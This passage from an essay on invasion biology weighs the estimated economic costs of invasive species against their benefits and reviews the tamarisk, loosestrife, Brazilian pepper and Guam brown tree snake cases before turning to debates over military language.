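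The IPBES figure of $423 billion is for 2019, and Simberloff and colleagues add that the report projects costs will quadruple every decade. At that rate, costs would grow by about 32% in two years. But $423 billion is 160% more than the top of the 2017 range, so most of the difference must come from changes in the data and methods, and comparing the published totals by date exaggerates the growth in costs. The database had grown to 13,123 entries by June 2021, according to *Global economic costs of herpetofauna invasions*, more than five times as many as in the first version.

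### Filling the gaps with a model

The documented costs cover places and species unevenly. Of the costs that Diagne and colleagues could assign to one region, 57% were in North America. Of the costs they could assign to plants, vertebrates or invertebrates, plants made up only 1.5%, even though invasive plants are numerous and farmers everywhere pay to get rid of weeds. Most of the missing costs are probably missing because nobody has recorded them in a form the database can use.

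Soto, Courtois and colleagues (2025), in *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs*, tried to estimate some of them. They took 162 species with reliable national costs in at least one country and predicted what each would cost in the other countries it has invaded. They first used climate, terrain and roads to estimate how much of each country suits the species. Then they scaled the known costs up or down. In one of their two models, the predicted cost in country $i$ is

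$$\hat{C}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_k \prod_{m}\left(\frac{V_{m,i}}{V_{m,k}}\right)^{\gamma_m}$$

where $C_k$ is the known cost in each of $n$ other countries, the $V$s are features such as national income, population, farmland and suitable area, and each power $\gamma_m$ measures how strongly a feature affects cost. If a weevil costs one country $100 million, and another country has four times the income but is otherwise identical, a power of ½ would give a prediction of $200 million. They estimated the powers from the countries with data and combined the result with that of a second statistical model.

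For these 162 species, the documented cost from 1960 to 2022 was about $127 billion. Adding predicted costs raised the total to $784 billion (range: $228 billion to $5 trillion), or $12.45 billion a year.

These figures come from the corrected paper, but much higher ones are still in circulation. Soto and colleagues first reported that the true cost was 1,646% higher than the documented cost, and the correction lowered this to 518%. Aletihad's *Invasive plant and animal species cost trillions in global damages, study reports* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, gave the total as more than $2.2 trillion, nearly three times the corrected figure. Europe's share of the global cost also changed. An ecologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The economic cost of some invasive species may be 1600% higher* (2025) put it at 71%, but it is 27% in the corrected version. The corrected text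 still mentions a "17-fold" gap in one place and costs "518 times higher" in another, although its own totals imply a factor of about six.

The journal's reviewers had already raised doubts about Soto's manuscript. One pointed out that the known costs come mainly from rich countries, where crops, wages and control methods differ from those in poor ones, and that giving predictions to two decimal places suggested a precision they didn't have. Another objected that a species seldom occupies all the land that suits it, so costs based on suitable land could be too high. The published paper includes a range and argues that the model adjusts for unoccupied land because it is fitted to real costs. But the fit is moderate, with the models accounting for 34% to 52% of the variation in damage and about a quarter of the variation in management spending. For some small countries, the predicted costs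 exceed national income.

Another team's model produces a much higher cost estimate. *Global extrapolation drastically increases estimated economic costs of biological invasions* covers 1,419 species, and plants account for most of the predicted cost.

| Estimate | What it covers | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Diagne and colleagues | Documented costs, 1970–2017 | $1.3 trillion | $27 billion |
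| Soto and colleagues | Documented and predicted costs of 162 species, 1960–2022 | $0.8 trillion | $12 billion |
| *Global extrapolation* | Predicted costs of 1,419 species in 184 countries, 1970–2020 | $10.3 trillion | $200 billion |

The three totals cover different species and years, so they don't contradict each other. They make it hard to argue that the documented total greatly overstates gross costs. Some entries are surely inflated, but the database contains no costs for most invasive species in most countries, and the omissions probably outweigh the exaggerations. The critics have a stronger case when they object that the totals leave out benefits.

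### Costs without benefits

Boltovskoy, Guiaşu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Misleading estimates of economic impacts of biological invasions* that the costs are overstated and the benefits left out. They object that the totals mix actual damage with other spending that may be a poor measure of damage, including money wasted on unnecessary or counterproductive control, which Davis and colleagues had complained about in the case of tamarisk. They also doubt some of the alleged damage. Their main objection is that the estimates count only the negative effects of introduced species and ignore the positive ones, which they believe most of these species have, so the calculation can only show a loss.

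They are right that the database leaves out benefits. It excluded studies that reported only benefits, and people who work with it acknowledge that it doesn't quantify them. How much this matters depends on the species. Haubrock and colleagues mention two introduced fishes, the dusky and the marbled spinefoot, that have grazed Mediterranean algal forests down to bare rock. In Cyprus the same fishes rank first in the volume and value of the catch. A count of costs would include the loss of the algae if someone had put a price on it, but would leave out the fishermen's income.

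A hypothetical introduced trout does $40 million of damage a year, costs $10 million to control and brings in $70 million from anglers. Its gross cost is $50 million, but the country seems to be $20 million better off with it. That overstates the benefit, because many of the anglers would otherwise have fished for something else. If they would have spent $50 million fishing for native fish, the trout adds only $20 million and the country loses $30 million overall. The same correction applies to costs. If a native beetle would have eaten a third of the grain that an introduced one eats, only two-thirds of the loss is due to the introduction. Estimates on both sides often omit this correction.

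*Benefits do not balance costs of biological invasions* (Carneiro, Hulme and colleagues, 2024) accepts that some invasive species bring benefits but gives three reasons not to subtract those benefits from the costs.

Carneiro and colleagues argue that benefits are rarer than costs and, as far as anyone has shown, much smaller. When they wrote, InvaCost contained more than $2 trillion in costs, and nobody had documented benefits on anything like that scale. They also point out that the value of farming, forestry and fish farming is mostly irrelevant here, because a crop that stays in its field is not an invasive species. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to count the wheat harvest as a benefit that offsets the damage done by zebra mussels. But the comparison of totals is weak evidence about how large the benefits are, because dozens of researchers spent years collecting costs and,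 as Carneiro and colleagues say, no comparable effort has gone into benefits. They also define invasive species as harmful, so such species "inherently imply the presence of costs". Under that definition, a species that spreads and does only good would never enter the comparison.

They also argue that benefits don't cancel costs, because the two usually fall on different people at different times. Companies in Europe make money from the red swamp crayfish, while the damage falls on farmers, water managers and people who fish for a living. A single net figure would hide this, so a government that cares about fairness should look at the costs and benefits separately. Still, a government deciding whether to remove the crayfish has to weigh one against the other somehow. Because the losers go uncompensated, there is reason to compensate them or tax the winners, but the winners' gains are still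 relevant to the decision.

The remaining reason for leaving benefits out is that pursuing them can do harm. In parts of Asia and Africa, people built charcoal businesses and power plants around mesquite, an introduced shrub, partly in the hope of controlling it. The shrub crowded out native plants and threatened resources that local communities relied on. Once an industry depends on an invader, it has a reason to oppose eradication. Carneiro and colleagues also worry that talk of benefits delays action while a population is still small enough to remove. This is a good argument against promoting invasive species as a resource, but a weaker one against measuring their benefits, since a full account of mesquite would include the damage and might well show a net loss.

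Carneiro and colleagues also compare invasive species with climate change. They say climate researchers would hardly treat a few local benefits as a sign of bias in how costs are counted. But economists who estimate the damage from climate change do subtract gains such as lower heating bills and longer growing seasons, and many still find a large net loss. If invasive species are as costly as defenders of invasion biology believe, counting the benefits should not change the conclusion much.

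### What a gross total can tell a government

A gross total shows that the problem is large enough to deserve attention. A breakdown by sector also shows who is paying, which helps a government decide whether importers or nurseries should contribute. For a species with no plausible benefits, such as a termite that eats houses, gross and net costs are nearly the same.

A list of costs can't show how much money a particular policy would save. A crop fungus that does $1 billion of damage a year would dominate the list even if nobody knew how to stop it. The next $2 million would be better spent on a newly arrived ant that does $5 million of damage a year, if that sum would eradicate it. A finance ministry most needs to know how cost-effectively management reduces long-term costs, but in *Damage costs from invasive species exceed management expenditure*, Bradshaw, Hulme and colleagues describe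 this as poorly understood.

Because the total includes management spending, a country that doubles its border inspections and keeps out every new pest raises its recorded cost of invasions. A neighbour that does nothing may record no cost for years, especially if no economists there are measuring the damage.

Defenders sometimes cite the gap between damage costs and management spending, a ratio of about 13 to 1 in Diagne and colleagues' data, as a sign that governments spend too little. That may be true, but the ratio would also be high if most of the damage came from widespread insects that no amount of money could remove. The case for spending more is stronger for newly arrived species. Soto and colleagues found that damage peaks about 46 years after a species is introduced, so a government that waits for large losses before acting will usually be too late to avoid them cheaply.

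### Do introduced species help native ones?

Monetary estimates leave out most of what ecologists care about. Schlaepfer, Sax and Olden (2011), in *The Potential Conservation Value of Non-Native Species*, argued that introduced species can also help conservation, for instance by providing food or shelter for rare animals or by filling the role of an extinct species. On Île aux Aigrettes, a small island off Mauritius, conservationists released giant tortoises from Aldabra to replace the extinct local ones, and the tortoises now spread the seeds of a native ebony tree.

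Vitule, Simberloff and three colleagues replied in 2012 that such effects are hard to predict and that harm may take a long time to appear, so the possibility of benefits is no reason to worry less about introductions. The tortoises are consistent with both views. They are a real benefit, but people chose them carefully, put them on a small island and could have removed them, unlike rats that arrive by accident on ships.

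Sax, Schlaepfer and Olden returned to the subject in *Valuing the contributions of non-native species to people and nature* (2022). They argued that ecologists have long been biased towards negative effects and should assess introduced species by the same broad set of values they apply to the rest of nature, including food, recreation and cultural attachment. Carneiro and colleagues object that this argument fails to distinguish introduced species in general from the invasive minority. The objection has some force, since few people dispute the value of introduced species such as apple trees. But the two groups are hard to separate in practice. Black locust, one of Haubrock and colleagues' examples, holds soil in place and feeds bees, but it also reduces native biodiversity.

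The best-known field study of a benefit from an invasive species is about honeysuckle. Several Asian species of the shrub have spread through the eastern United States, where land managers often cut them down. Gleditsch and Carlo (2011), in *Fruit quantity of invasive shrubs predicts the abundance of common native avian frugivores*, counted birds and fruit around State College, Pennsylvania. Places with more honeysuckle fruit had more native fruit-eating birds, especially robins and catbirds. Gleditsch and Carlo then set out potted nightshade, a native plant, and birds took about 30% more of its berries in places with dense honeysuckle than in places without it. The honeysuckle was apparently attracting birds that also spread the native plant's seeds.

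The berry experiment is stronger evidence than the bird counts, because the plants were the same in both places. But birds may gather around honeysuckle without becoming more numerous across the region. The birds that benefited were also common ones. And a shrub that feeds birds in autumn may harm them in spring. Schmidt and Whelan found in 1999 that predators in Illinois raided more robins' nests in introduced honeysuckle and buckthorn than in native shrubs. As mentioned earlier, woodland herbs also produced fewer seeds near an invasive honeysuckle. Clearing the shrubs could therefore hurt some native species and help others, so a manager would need to know which ones live there.

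### Two scales, one for harm and one for benefit

Ecologists now have a standard way to record how introduced species harm and benefit native species. Blackburn and colleagues proposed EICAT, the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa, in 2014, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature adopted it in 2020. EICAT ranks harm on five levels. Vimercati and colleagues (2022) added a counterpart for benefits in *The EICAT+ framework enables classification of positive impacts of alien taxa on native biodiversity*.

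| Level | EICAT (harm to native species) | EICAT+ (benefit to native species) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No noticeable harm to individuals | No noticeable benefit to individuals |
| Minor | Individuals do worse (they grow less or have fewer young, for example), but no population shrinks | Individuals do better, but no population grows |
| Moderate | A native population shrinks but survives | A native population grows |
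| Major | A native population disappears locally but could return if the introduced species were gone | A native population escapes local extinction, or returns after one, in the short term |
| Massive | A native species disappears locally for good, or dies out worldwide | A native population escapes extinction, or returns after one, in the long term |

The scales replace vague words like "significant" with events that somebody can check. A predator that eats a few native frogs without reducing their numbers is Minor, while the brown tree snake is Massive. This goes some way towards answering Sagoff's charge that ecologists count every change as damage, because a change has to make native organisms worse off to register at all. It doesn't remove the value judgement. Both scales measure effects on native species only, so an introduced bird that benefits from an introduced bush scores nothing.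 (A separate scale, SEICAT, ranks harm to people by how far they have to change or give up activities such as fishing.)

Assessors are not supposed to subtract the harm score from the benefit score. On the evidence above, honeysuckle would score Minor for harm, because of the herbs' lost seeds, and Minor or Moderate for benefit, depending on whether bird populations grew. A manager learns more from "Minor harm, Moderate benefit" than from a net score of plus one, because the separate scores distinguish the effects on herbs from those on birds, and somebody may care about one more than the other.

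Assessors using EICAT normally classify a species by its worst effect documented anywhere. This is useful to a border agency, which wants to know what a species is capable of, but it is less useful as a description of typical behaviour. A rat species that wiped out a bird species on one island is classified as Massive even in a city where it mostly eats rubbish. On both scales, a species that ecologists have studied 200 times has also had more chances to reach a high level than one they have studied twice.

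### Are 85% of impacts really negative?

The IPBES report found that 85% of documented impacts were negative, but sources differ on which impacts that figure covers. Carneiro and colleagues say it covers 3,783 documented impacts on people's quality of life. Simberloff and colleagues say it covers all documented impacts of non-native species, and cite it as evidence against the charge of bias.

The wording matters because the report defines "invasive" by harm, which excludes species with only good or neutral effects. If species are selected for doing harm, we would expect most of their recorded impacts to be harmful. The 85% figure therefore can't be applied to introduced species in general, and it doesn't mean that 85% of them are harmful.

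Even among invasive species, the percentage depends on what researchers wrote down. If they are $r$ times as likely to record a negative impact as a positive one, then

$$\frac{\text{true negatives}}{\text{true positives}} = \frac{1}{r}\times\frac{85}{15}$$

With no reporting bias ($r = 1$), the true share of negative impacts is 85%. If negative impacts are twice as likely as positive ones to be reported in the literature, the true share is 74%, and if they are three times as likely, it is 65%. The two would be equally common only if negative impacts were nearly six times as likely to be reported.

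A sixfold bias could come from what ecologists choose to measure. They tend to study known pests and to measure the losses they expect. EICAT+, the standard scale for benefits, came out only the year before the report, so most of the literature behind the 85% was written when only harm had a standard scale. Serino and Marvier's check of abstracts does make a bias that large unlikely in how results are written up.

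Reports from people who are not ecologists, and so have no careers in invasion biology to protect, offer a partial check. Carneiro and colleagues cite accounts from some Indigenous peoples and local communities in which 92% of the impacts of invasive species on nature were negative. They also describe a database by Kelsch and colleagues of local residents' reports about invasive species, in which costs were more common than benefits. But these people were describing species that researchers already considered invasive, so the same selection probably affects their reports. The benefits they did mention were often practical, such as fuel, food and medicine, which a study of native plants would miss.

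Most impacts of invasive species are therefore probably harmful, though the true share may be well below 85%. The percentage also gives every impact the same weight, so a hundred small benefits could outnumber one extinction without coming close to making up for it.

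## Which alarms proved wrong, and which came too late?

A manager can learn little from averages across thousands of species about what happens when people misjudge one of them. People may spend years fighting a species that does little harm, or ignore one that later does a great deal. Critics of invasion biology often cite tamarisk, a shrub of the American Southwest, as an example of the first mistake, and defenders cite Brazilian pepper in Florida as an example of the second. Such cases show that both mistakes happen, but not which is more common, because people picked them for having gone wrong. They also show what people knew when they made each decision, who bore the consequences of the mistake and whether anyone could undo it.

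### Tamarisk and the missing water

Tamarisk, or saltcedar, is a group of shrubs and small trees from Eurasia and Africa that gardeners brought to the United States in the early 1800s. Politicians and government scientists later encouraged people to plant it to control erosion because it tolerates drought and salt. Opinion turned against it in the 1930s, when water ran short in parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Texas. Federal hydrologists, under pressure to find more water for development and later for wartime copper mining, began describing tamarisk as a foreign plant that stole water. Agencies fought it on and off for 70 years from 1942, using herbicides, bulldozers and a machine called the LeTourneau Tree Crusher.

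Clearing tamarisk adds water to a river only if tamarisk uses more water than the plants that replace it and the saved water reaches the river. The evidence has mostly gone against both assumptions.

The best-known evidence for alarm about tamarisk's water use was that a single tree uses 200 gallons (757 litres) a day. According to High Country News' *A water hog redeemed*, the U.S. Geological Survey traced this number to a 1987 paper whose authors never explained how they got it. A 2007 estimate was 32 gallons a day, about the same as for native cottonwoods and willows. *Saltcedar Water Use* (2007) links the higher figure to "massive control and removal efforts", though nobody had proved that these could save water at the scale of a stream.

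Trees vary so much in size that hydrologists prefer to measure the depth of water a stand uses in a year. Nagler, Morino and colleagues (2009), in *Wide-area estimates of saltcedar (Tamarix spp.) evapotranspiration on the lower Colorado River*, put tamarisk's annual use at about 1.15 metres at one site. Tamarisk grew much better than native trees and shrubs on ground that had become salty, but released water at a similar rate.

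The old number is still in circulation. It appears in the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Concurrent Resolution 2046* (2025), which both chambers of the state legislature passed and which calls for eradicating tamarisk. The resolution also gives a figure of 672 acre-feet of water per acre per year, which is what 3,000 trees to the acre would use at 200 gallons each:

$$\frac{3{,}000 \times 200 \times 365}{325{,}851} \approx 672$$

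An acre-foot is 325,851 gallons, enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, so the trees would use a layer of water 672 feet deep every year, nearly 180 times what Nagler and colleagues measured. Over the two million acres of tamarisk given in the same resolution, that comes to about three times the annual flow of the Mississippi. Even the 32-gallon estimate gives an absurd result if we multiply it by 3,000 trees per acre, because trees packed that closely are small and share sunlight and groundwater.

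It is harder to tell whether clearing tamarisk can save any water at all. The best evidence comes from the Pecos River in Texas, where Hatler and Hart (2009), in *Water Loss and Salvage in Saltcedar (Tamarix spp.) Stands*, estimated water use from the daily rise and fall of the groundwater. A stand treated with herbicide was losing 82% less water two years after treatment, but only 31% less after four years.

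However, this is water saved within the stand. McDonald (2010), in *Hydrologic Impacts of Saltcedar Control Along a Regulated Dryland River*, a thesis Hart co-supervised, studied the same river and noted that agencies had spent tens of millions of dollars on tamarisk control in the Southwest without any demonstrated increase in streamflow. *Tamarix transpiration along a semiarid river has negligible impact on water resources* (2015) offers an explanation: the trees use very little water compared with what the river carries.

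The two results are compatible. Suppose 100 hectares of tamarisk use a metre of water a year and clearing the trees saves 31% of that, or about 10 litres a second. If the river carries 2,000 litres a second, its flow would rise by at most 0.5%, too little for an ordinary gauge to detect. Clearing may save more on higher ground, where dryland grasses would replace tamarisk, whose deep roots reach water that native trees can't. Tim Carlson of the Tamarisk Coalition, a group that works to control the plant, told High Country News that this was plausible but that no good research had shown a lasting saving. Tamarisk uses a lot of water, as riverside trees generally do, but the claim that it uses far more than native trees was wrong.

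People also blamed tamarisk for displacing native trees and making the soil saltier. In *Changing perceptions of change*, Stromberg, Chew and colleagues (2009) accuse scientists of keeping its bad reputation alive by citing outdated sources, applying results too widely and treating correlations as causes. Stromberg and Chew, two of the four authors, later signed the 2011 comment in *Nature*, so they were not neutral. But the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the federal agency responsible for endangered wildlife, now largely agrees with them. Its *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher (Empidonax traillii extimus) 5-Year Status Review* (2025) concludes that tamarisk spread along rivers that people had already altered with dams, groundwater pumping and changes in land use. Where rivers still flood and flow more or less naturally, native trees compete well without help.

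Tamarisk does cause some harm. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, the 2010 federal assessment that dismissed the water claim also found that dense stands tend to be poorer habitat for wildlife and can block access to rivers, damage irrigation canals and create a fire hazard. These are local reasons to clear particular stands, and they give little support to a campaign to save the Colorado River by removing the plant everywhere.

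### The $80 million and the beetles

Critics often mention that Congress authorised $80 million for tamarisk control between 2005 and 2009. The sum matches the total in the *Salt Cedar and Russian Olive Control Demonstration Act* (2006), which allowed $20 million for fiscal year 2006 and $15 million for each of the next four. But authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later. Merritt and Shafroth (2010), in *Demonstration projects and long-term considerations associated with saltcedar and Russian olive control*, wrote that Congress had not yet appropriated funds for the demonstration projects, which were the main part of the programme. McDonald's "tens of millions" is therefore a safer estimate of what the mistake cost than $80 million. The $1 billion figure in the U.S. Forest Service's *Management of Saltcedar and Russian Olive on National Forest Lands* covers river restoration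 in general in the Southwest since the 1980s.

The Act also ordered the scientific assessment that undermined the water claim. Congress was sensible to request it, but did so more than 60 years after the campaign began.

The more serious harm was to the southwestern willow flycatcher, a small bird listed as endangered by the government in 1995. As willows disappeared from altered rivers, the flycatchers began nesting in tamarisk. According to the Fish and Wildlife Service, 62% of their territories contain a substantial amount of it. Critics overstate the bird's reliance on tamarisk when they call it the preferred habitat. At St George in Utah, 98 of 116 nests between 2014 and 2022 were in tamarisk, but Edwards and Woodhouse (2025), in *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Monitoring, May-August 2025*, found only 4 of 12 there in 2025, with most of the others in willow.

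Meanwhile, the Department of Agriculture had been looking for an insect that would eat tamarisk. It chose leaf beetles from Asia and the Mediterranean, tested them in the open field from 1998 to 2000 and began releasing them more widely in 2001. In 2005 its plant health agency, APHIS, started a control programme in the northern states.

The department consulted the Fish and Wildlife Service about the flycatcher before the trials, and APHIS agreed not to release beetles within 200 miles of the bird's habitat, according to High Country News. Officials also thought that the beetles were unlikely to thrive south of 38 degrees north, that they would defoliate tamarisk gradually, and that native plants would recover as it declined.

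They were wrong about all of this. The beetles spread by about 25 miles a year, and people deliberately carried some of them into flycatcher habitat, as APHIS's *Availability of an Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2019) acknowledges. The beetles reached St George, at 37 degrees north, in 2006. In 2009 they stripped the trees there at the height of the breeding season, exposing nests to heat and predators. The share of nests that produced at least one fledgling fell from 70% in 2008 to 13%.

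APHIS ended the programme, by then active in 13 states, in June 2010. In *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar*, Dowdy (2010) cancelled all permits for releasing the beetles or moving them between states, and warned that anyone who moved them without permission could be fined up to $250,000. But it was too late to recall the beetles already in the wild, which now live across most of the flycatcher's range. An environmental group sued in 2013, and three years later a court ruled that APHIS had failed in its legal duty to help conserve endangered species.

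How much the beetles hurt the flycatcher depended on what else grew nearby. At St George, many birds moved to willows the next year and bred more successfully. Territories there fell from 16 in 2008 to 7 in 2011, then fluctuated, and there were 13 in 2025. At Mormon Mesa in Nevada, the birds had no native trees to move to. Two years of defoliation killed back 84% of the tamarisk, and the flycatcher population shrank. Along the lower Colorado River, surveyors counted about 30 territories in 2004 and none in 2024. The beetles weren't the only cause of that decline, because it began before they arrived in 2017, and fires and river management also damaged the habitat.

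The worst may be still to come, because the beetles recently reached central Arizona, where two of the largest flycatcher populations nest mainly in tamarisk. The Fish and Wildlife Service expects both populations to decline. Defoliation also leaves dead leaves and twigs that feed fires. In May 2025 a fire on the Gila River destroyed nearly all the flycatcher habitat in an area where surveyors had counted 331 territories the year before, about a fifth of the estimated total for the subspecies. Beetles had stripped those trees from time to time, but tamarisk burns easily even when beetles haven't defoliated it.

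Tamarisk is the critics' favourite case, but the beetles released to control it are also an introduced species, and they spread further and faster than the experts who released them had predicted. The case could therefore also be used to argue for more caution about introductions. The error about tamarisk's water use was easier to correct than the release of the beetles, because a government can stop paying for bulldozers to clear the shrub.

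Removing tamarisk can still work if people also provide the conditions native trees need. At one St George site, crews selectively cleared tamarisk between 2011 and 2013, planted willows and redirected water there. The flycatchers had not nested at the site before, but by 2025 they had bred there for five years in a row. Clearing alone usually achieves less. The Fish and Wildlife Service cites a study of 416 sites by Gonzalez and colleagues, who found only small increases in native plant cover after active removal and more secondary weeds, especially after burning or using heavy machinery.

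People still argue for clearing tamarisk to save water. In June 2026 the Arizona congressman Biggs proposed reserving at least $5 million for managing vegetation to save water in the Colorado basin, including by removing tamarisk (*Amendment to H.R. 9022, as Reported*, 2026).

### Purple loosestrife and devil's claw

Purple loosestrife is a tall Eurasian wetland plant that reached eastern North America by the early 1800s, partly in soil that ships carried as ballast. It attracted little concern until the 1930s, when it spread along the St Lawrence River. By the 1980s wildlife agencies were warning that it crowded out native plants and ruined marshes for birds, and newspapers later called it a killer of wetlands. Pimentel and colleagues estimated its cost at $45 million a year.

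In 1998, Heather Hager and Karen McCoy looked for evidence that loosestrife was harmful and found little. They thought people had assumed from the start that it was a problem, and later writers had repeated the assumption without testing it. Claude Lavoie reached a similar conclusion in a longer history of the invasion in 2010. The most common claim was that loosestrife replaces native plants until almost nothing else grows, but Lavoie found at most one case where researchers had observed this in nature.

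There is also evidence that purple loosestrife does harm. Bernd Blossey, who led the work on its biological control, and two colleagues argued in 2001 that it changes how nutrients move through wetlands and that some specialised marsh birds avoid it. In an experiment published the following year, Beverly Brown and colleagues found that a native relative of loosestrife received fewer visits from pollinators and set less seed when purple loosestrife grew among it. This harm is real but far milder than the death of a wetland, so the harm from loosestrife was probably exaggerated.

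The decision to control loosestrife was also easier to defend than the decision about tamarisk. In 1992 the United States and Canada began releasing European leaf beetles that feed on loosestrife. The beetles reduced it at many sites, and no endangered bird depended on the plant. If critics are right about loosestrife, the public paid for work that was mostly unnecessary. These beetles can't be recalled either, so the authorities took a similar risk, but with less at stake.

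Devil's claw, a plant brought to Australia from Mexico in the 19th century, probably as a garden curiosity, is a smaller example. For 20 years, park staff and hundreds of volunteers dug it up by hand along 60 kilometres of creek bed in Gregory National Park, but it still grows there and is abundant on the cattle stations next door. Critics cite work by Mark Gardener and colleagues as showing little evidence that it reduces biodiversity or disrupts nutrient cycling. If the weeding was a mistake, it mostly used up labour that the park needed elsewhere, and the park can stop at any time. But the weeding may have kept devil's claw too sparse to do much damage, so a fair test would be to look for damage on the cattle stations, where the plant is common.

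### Brazilian pepper in Florida

Nurseries brought Brazilian pepper to Florida in the 19th century as an ornamental shrub. For decades it stayed mostly where people planted it. Around the middle of the 20th century, botanists began to notice it spreading on its own. It now grows on roughly 280,000 hectares of the state, often in thickets that shade out most other plants. *Non-natives*, which 141 scientists signed, warned about this kind of delayed harm.

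Simberloff and colleagues write that ecologists have documented many such lags, but a lag can have several causes, and what people could have known depends on the cause. A slow-growing population may take that long to become noticeable. In south Florida, people also drained wetlands and abandoned farms, which gave the shrub new places to grow. Geneticists later found that it had been introduced at least twice, on opposite coasts, and that the two strains had interbred. The hybrids survive and grow better than either parent strain, so the shrub that spread was partly a different plant from the one nurseries had sold.

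J. J. Ewel, whose chapter the 141 scientists cited, argued that an invasion often reveals more about the condition of the invaded community than about any special aggressiveness in the invader. Much the same is true of tamarisk, which also spread after people had changed the water. Whether people helped a species spread doesn't settle whether the alarm about it was justified, so researchers have to measure the damage separately. In Florida, they have better measurements of the area Brazilian pepper covers than of its effects.

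The cost is clearest in a former farming area of Everglades National Park called the Hole-in-the-Donut, where farmers had broken up the limestone with heavy ploughs to make soil. After farming ended in 1975, Brazilian pepper took over, and it grew back when park staff cut, burned or poisoned it. The staff eventually found that they could restore the wetland only by scraping the soil down to bedrock, which they have done across more than 2,000 hectares. The wetland has recovered there, but nobody could afford to do this across the whole infested area. In 2019 the Department of Agriculture approved the release of two South American insects that attack the shrub. Florida's beekeepers had reason to object, because they rely on the shrub's flowers for honey.

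Around 1900, a ban on sales and a few years of pulling up garden shrubs might have been enough, at little cost. But nobody in Florida had evidence of harm then, and officials would have had no reason to single out this shrub from hundreds of other foreign ornamentals. A rule strict enough to stop it would have stopped many harmless plants too. The more realistic opportunity came in the 1950s, when the shrub was visibly spreading but still covered much less land than it later did. Even then, control would have meant spending money on a plant whose effects few people had studied.

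### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake reached Guam soon after World War II, probably as a stowaway in military cargo from the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea. Guam's birds had evolved without any snake that hunted them in trees at night. People saw the first snakes near the port in the early 1950s, and by the late 1960s the species had spread across the island. Forest birds began to disappear from the south in the 1960s, and the losses then moved north.

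For years most biologists looked for another cause. They had reason to suspect pesticides, since the military had sprayed the island heavily with DDT, and disease, since avian malaria had devastated birds in Hawaii. People also blamed hunting, typhoons and the loss of forest. No snake had been known to wipe out a whole island's birds. The snakes hunt at night and hide by day, so few people had any idea how many there were.

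Julie Savidge, a biologist who went to Guam in the early 1980s, tested these explanations against one another. Pesticide residues were too low to account for the decline, and she found no disease that could explain it in blood samples or in caged birds exposed to local mosquitoes. The spread of the snake matched the order in which birds had vanished from different parts of the island. Savidge also put live quail in traps in the forest, and snakes ate them much faster where the native birds had gone than where some survived.

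Savidge published the results in 1987, when most of the forest birds were already gone. Ten of Guam's 12 native forest bird species eventually disappeared from the wild there. Snakes climbing power lines also caused well over a thousand power cuts between 1978 and 1997, and the island's residents and businesses bore much of the cost. Haldre Rogers and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the loss of birds to carry seeds had reduced new seedlings by 61% to 92% in two common tree species.

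On Guam, unlike in Florida, evidence of harm was available while there was still something to save. In the late 1960s nobody could have proved that the snake was responsible, but the birds were disappearing from the south and were still common in the north. Biologists at the time already had most of the technology needed for Savidge's comparison of snake and bird records and for the quail traps. If they had identified the cause ten years earlier, officials probably couldn't have eradicated the snake, which had already spread too widely. But they might have trapped snakes around the last good forest in the north and taken more species into captivity. Preventing the invasion would have meant searching cargo for snakes in the 1940s, when hardly anyone thought of them as a threat to an island's birds.

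Some of the damage is reversible because zookeepers and wildlife staff bred two species, the Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher, in captivity in time to save them. Biologists have since released rails on the nearby islands of Rota and Cocos and, in 2024, kingfishers on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of kilometres away. The Guam flycatcher is extinct. On Guam, workers inspect outgoing cargo with trained dogs and drop dead mice laced with a painkiller that is poisonous to snakes, but the brown tree snake is still abundant. In 2020 biologists also found it on Cocos, where they had released rails ten years earlier because the island had no snakes.

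## Does military and nativist language distort the science?

Federal hydrologists helped turn people against tamarisk by describing it as a foreign plant that stole water. Critics think this kind of language makes such mistakes more likely, and they make two charges that people often conflate. The first is that military words like "invader", "battle" and "enemy" mislead scientists and the public about what introduced species do. The second is that preferring native species resembles hostility to foreigners, or even encourages it. The charges are independent, since a biologist can use military language about a weed without caring which country it came from.

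### Larson's case against the war metaphor

In 2019, British MPs called for a "citizens' army" to fight invasive species, according to The Biologist's *Watch your language* (2020), and The Sun wrote of plans to "blitz" non-native ones. Scientists use military terms too. "Enemy release" is the hypothesis that introduced species flourish because they have left their predators and parasites behind, and "novel weapons" is the hypothesis that some plants poison neighbours that have never been exposed to their chemicals.

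Larson (2005), in *The war of the roses*, argues that military language is misleading. A war needs two opposing sides, but people carry introduced species around the world and create the disturbed ground where many of them thrive. Fire ants in the United States spread into habitat that bulldozers had cleared. Someone who thinks of the ants as an enemy will use insecticide and may not think about the bulldozers. Someone could make the same mistake with tamarisk, which spread along rivers that people had already dammed.

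People also expect to win a war, but many invasions are irreversible. Some introduced plants have interbred with native ones, so one can't be removed without the other. Native animals may also have come to depend on an introduced species. In California's Central Valley, for example, the declining tricolored blackbird nests in patches of introduced Himalayan blackberry. Larson adds that talk of a general enemy encourages people to treat all invasive species as equally bad, when managers should consider them case by case.

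These are real mistakes, but people can make them in any vocabulary. An agency that writes about "vegetation management" can still forget the dam. People who use the metaphor also don't always exaggerate how many species are harmful. Larson quotes a popular book that compares introductions to a bombardment in which 90% of the bombs are duds and 1% go off, which is close to the old tens rule.

Larson also thinks that military language causes conflict between people. In 1997 California's fish and game department announced it would poison invasive pike in a reservoir that supplied the town of Portola, and residents felt that the war was against them. On Anacapa Island, off southern California, the National Park Service spent $1 million dropping rat poison from helicopters, which led to a long dispute with an animal rights group. Larson asks whether the rhetoric contributed in either case, but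 a simpler explanation is that Portola's residents didn't want poison in their water and the activists objected to poisoning rats. Anacapa also counts against Larson's doubt that such wars can be won, because the rats were gone by 2002 and seabirds have bred more successfully there since.

The argument about scientists' credibility is harder to dismiss. Very intense language can push an audience the other way, which Larson calls the "boomerang effect". Leland Yee, a San Francisco politician, once played down the problem by asking how many of the city's residents were "invasive exotics" who had taken root there. Larson also cites research in the Pacific Northwest, where people active in decisions about natural resources wanted ecologists to help apply their knowledge rather than campaign for particular decisions. However, that research was about advocacy rather than language, and a scientist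 can campaign in neutral words or use the term "enemy release" without campaigning.

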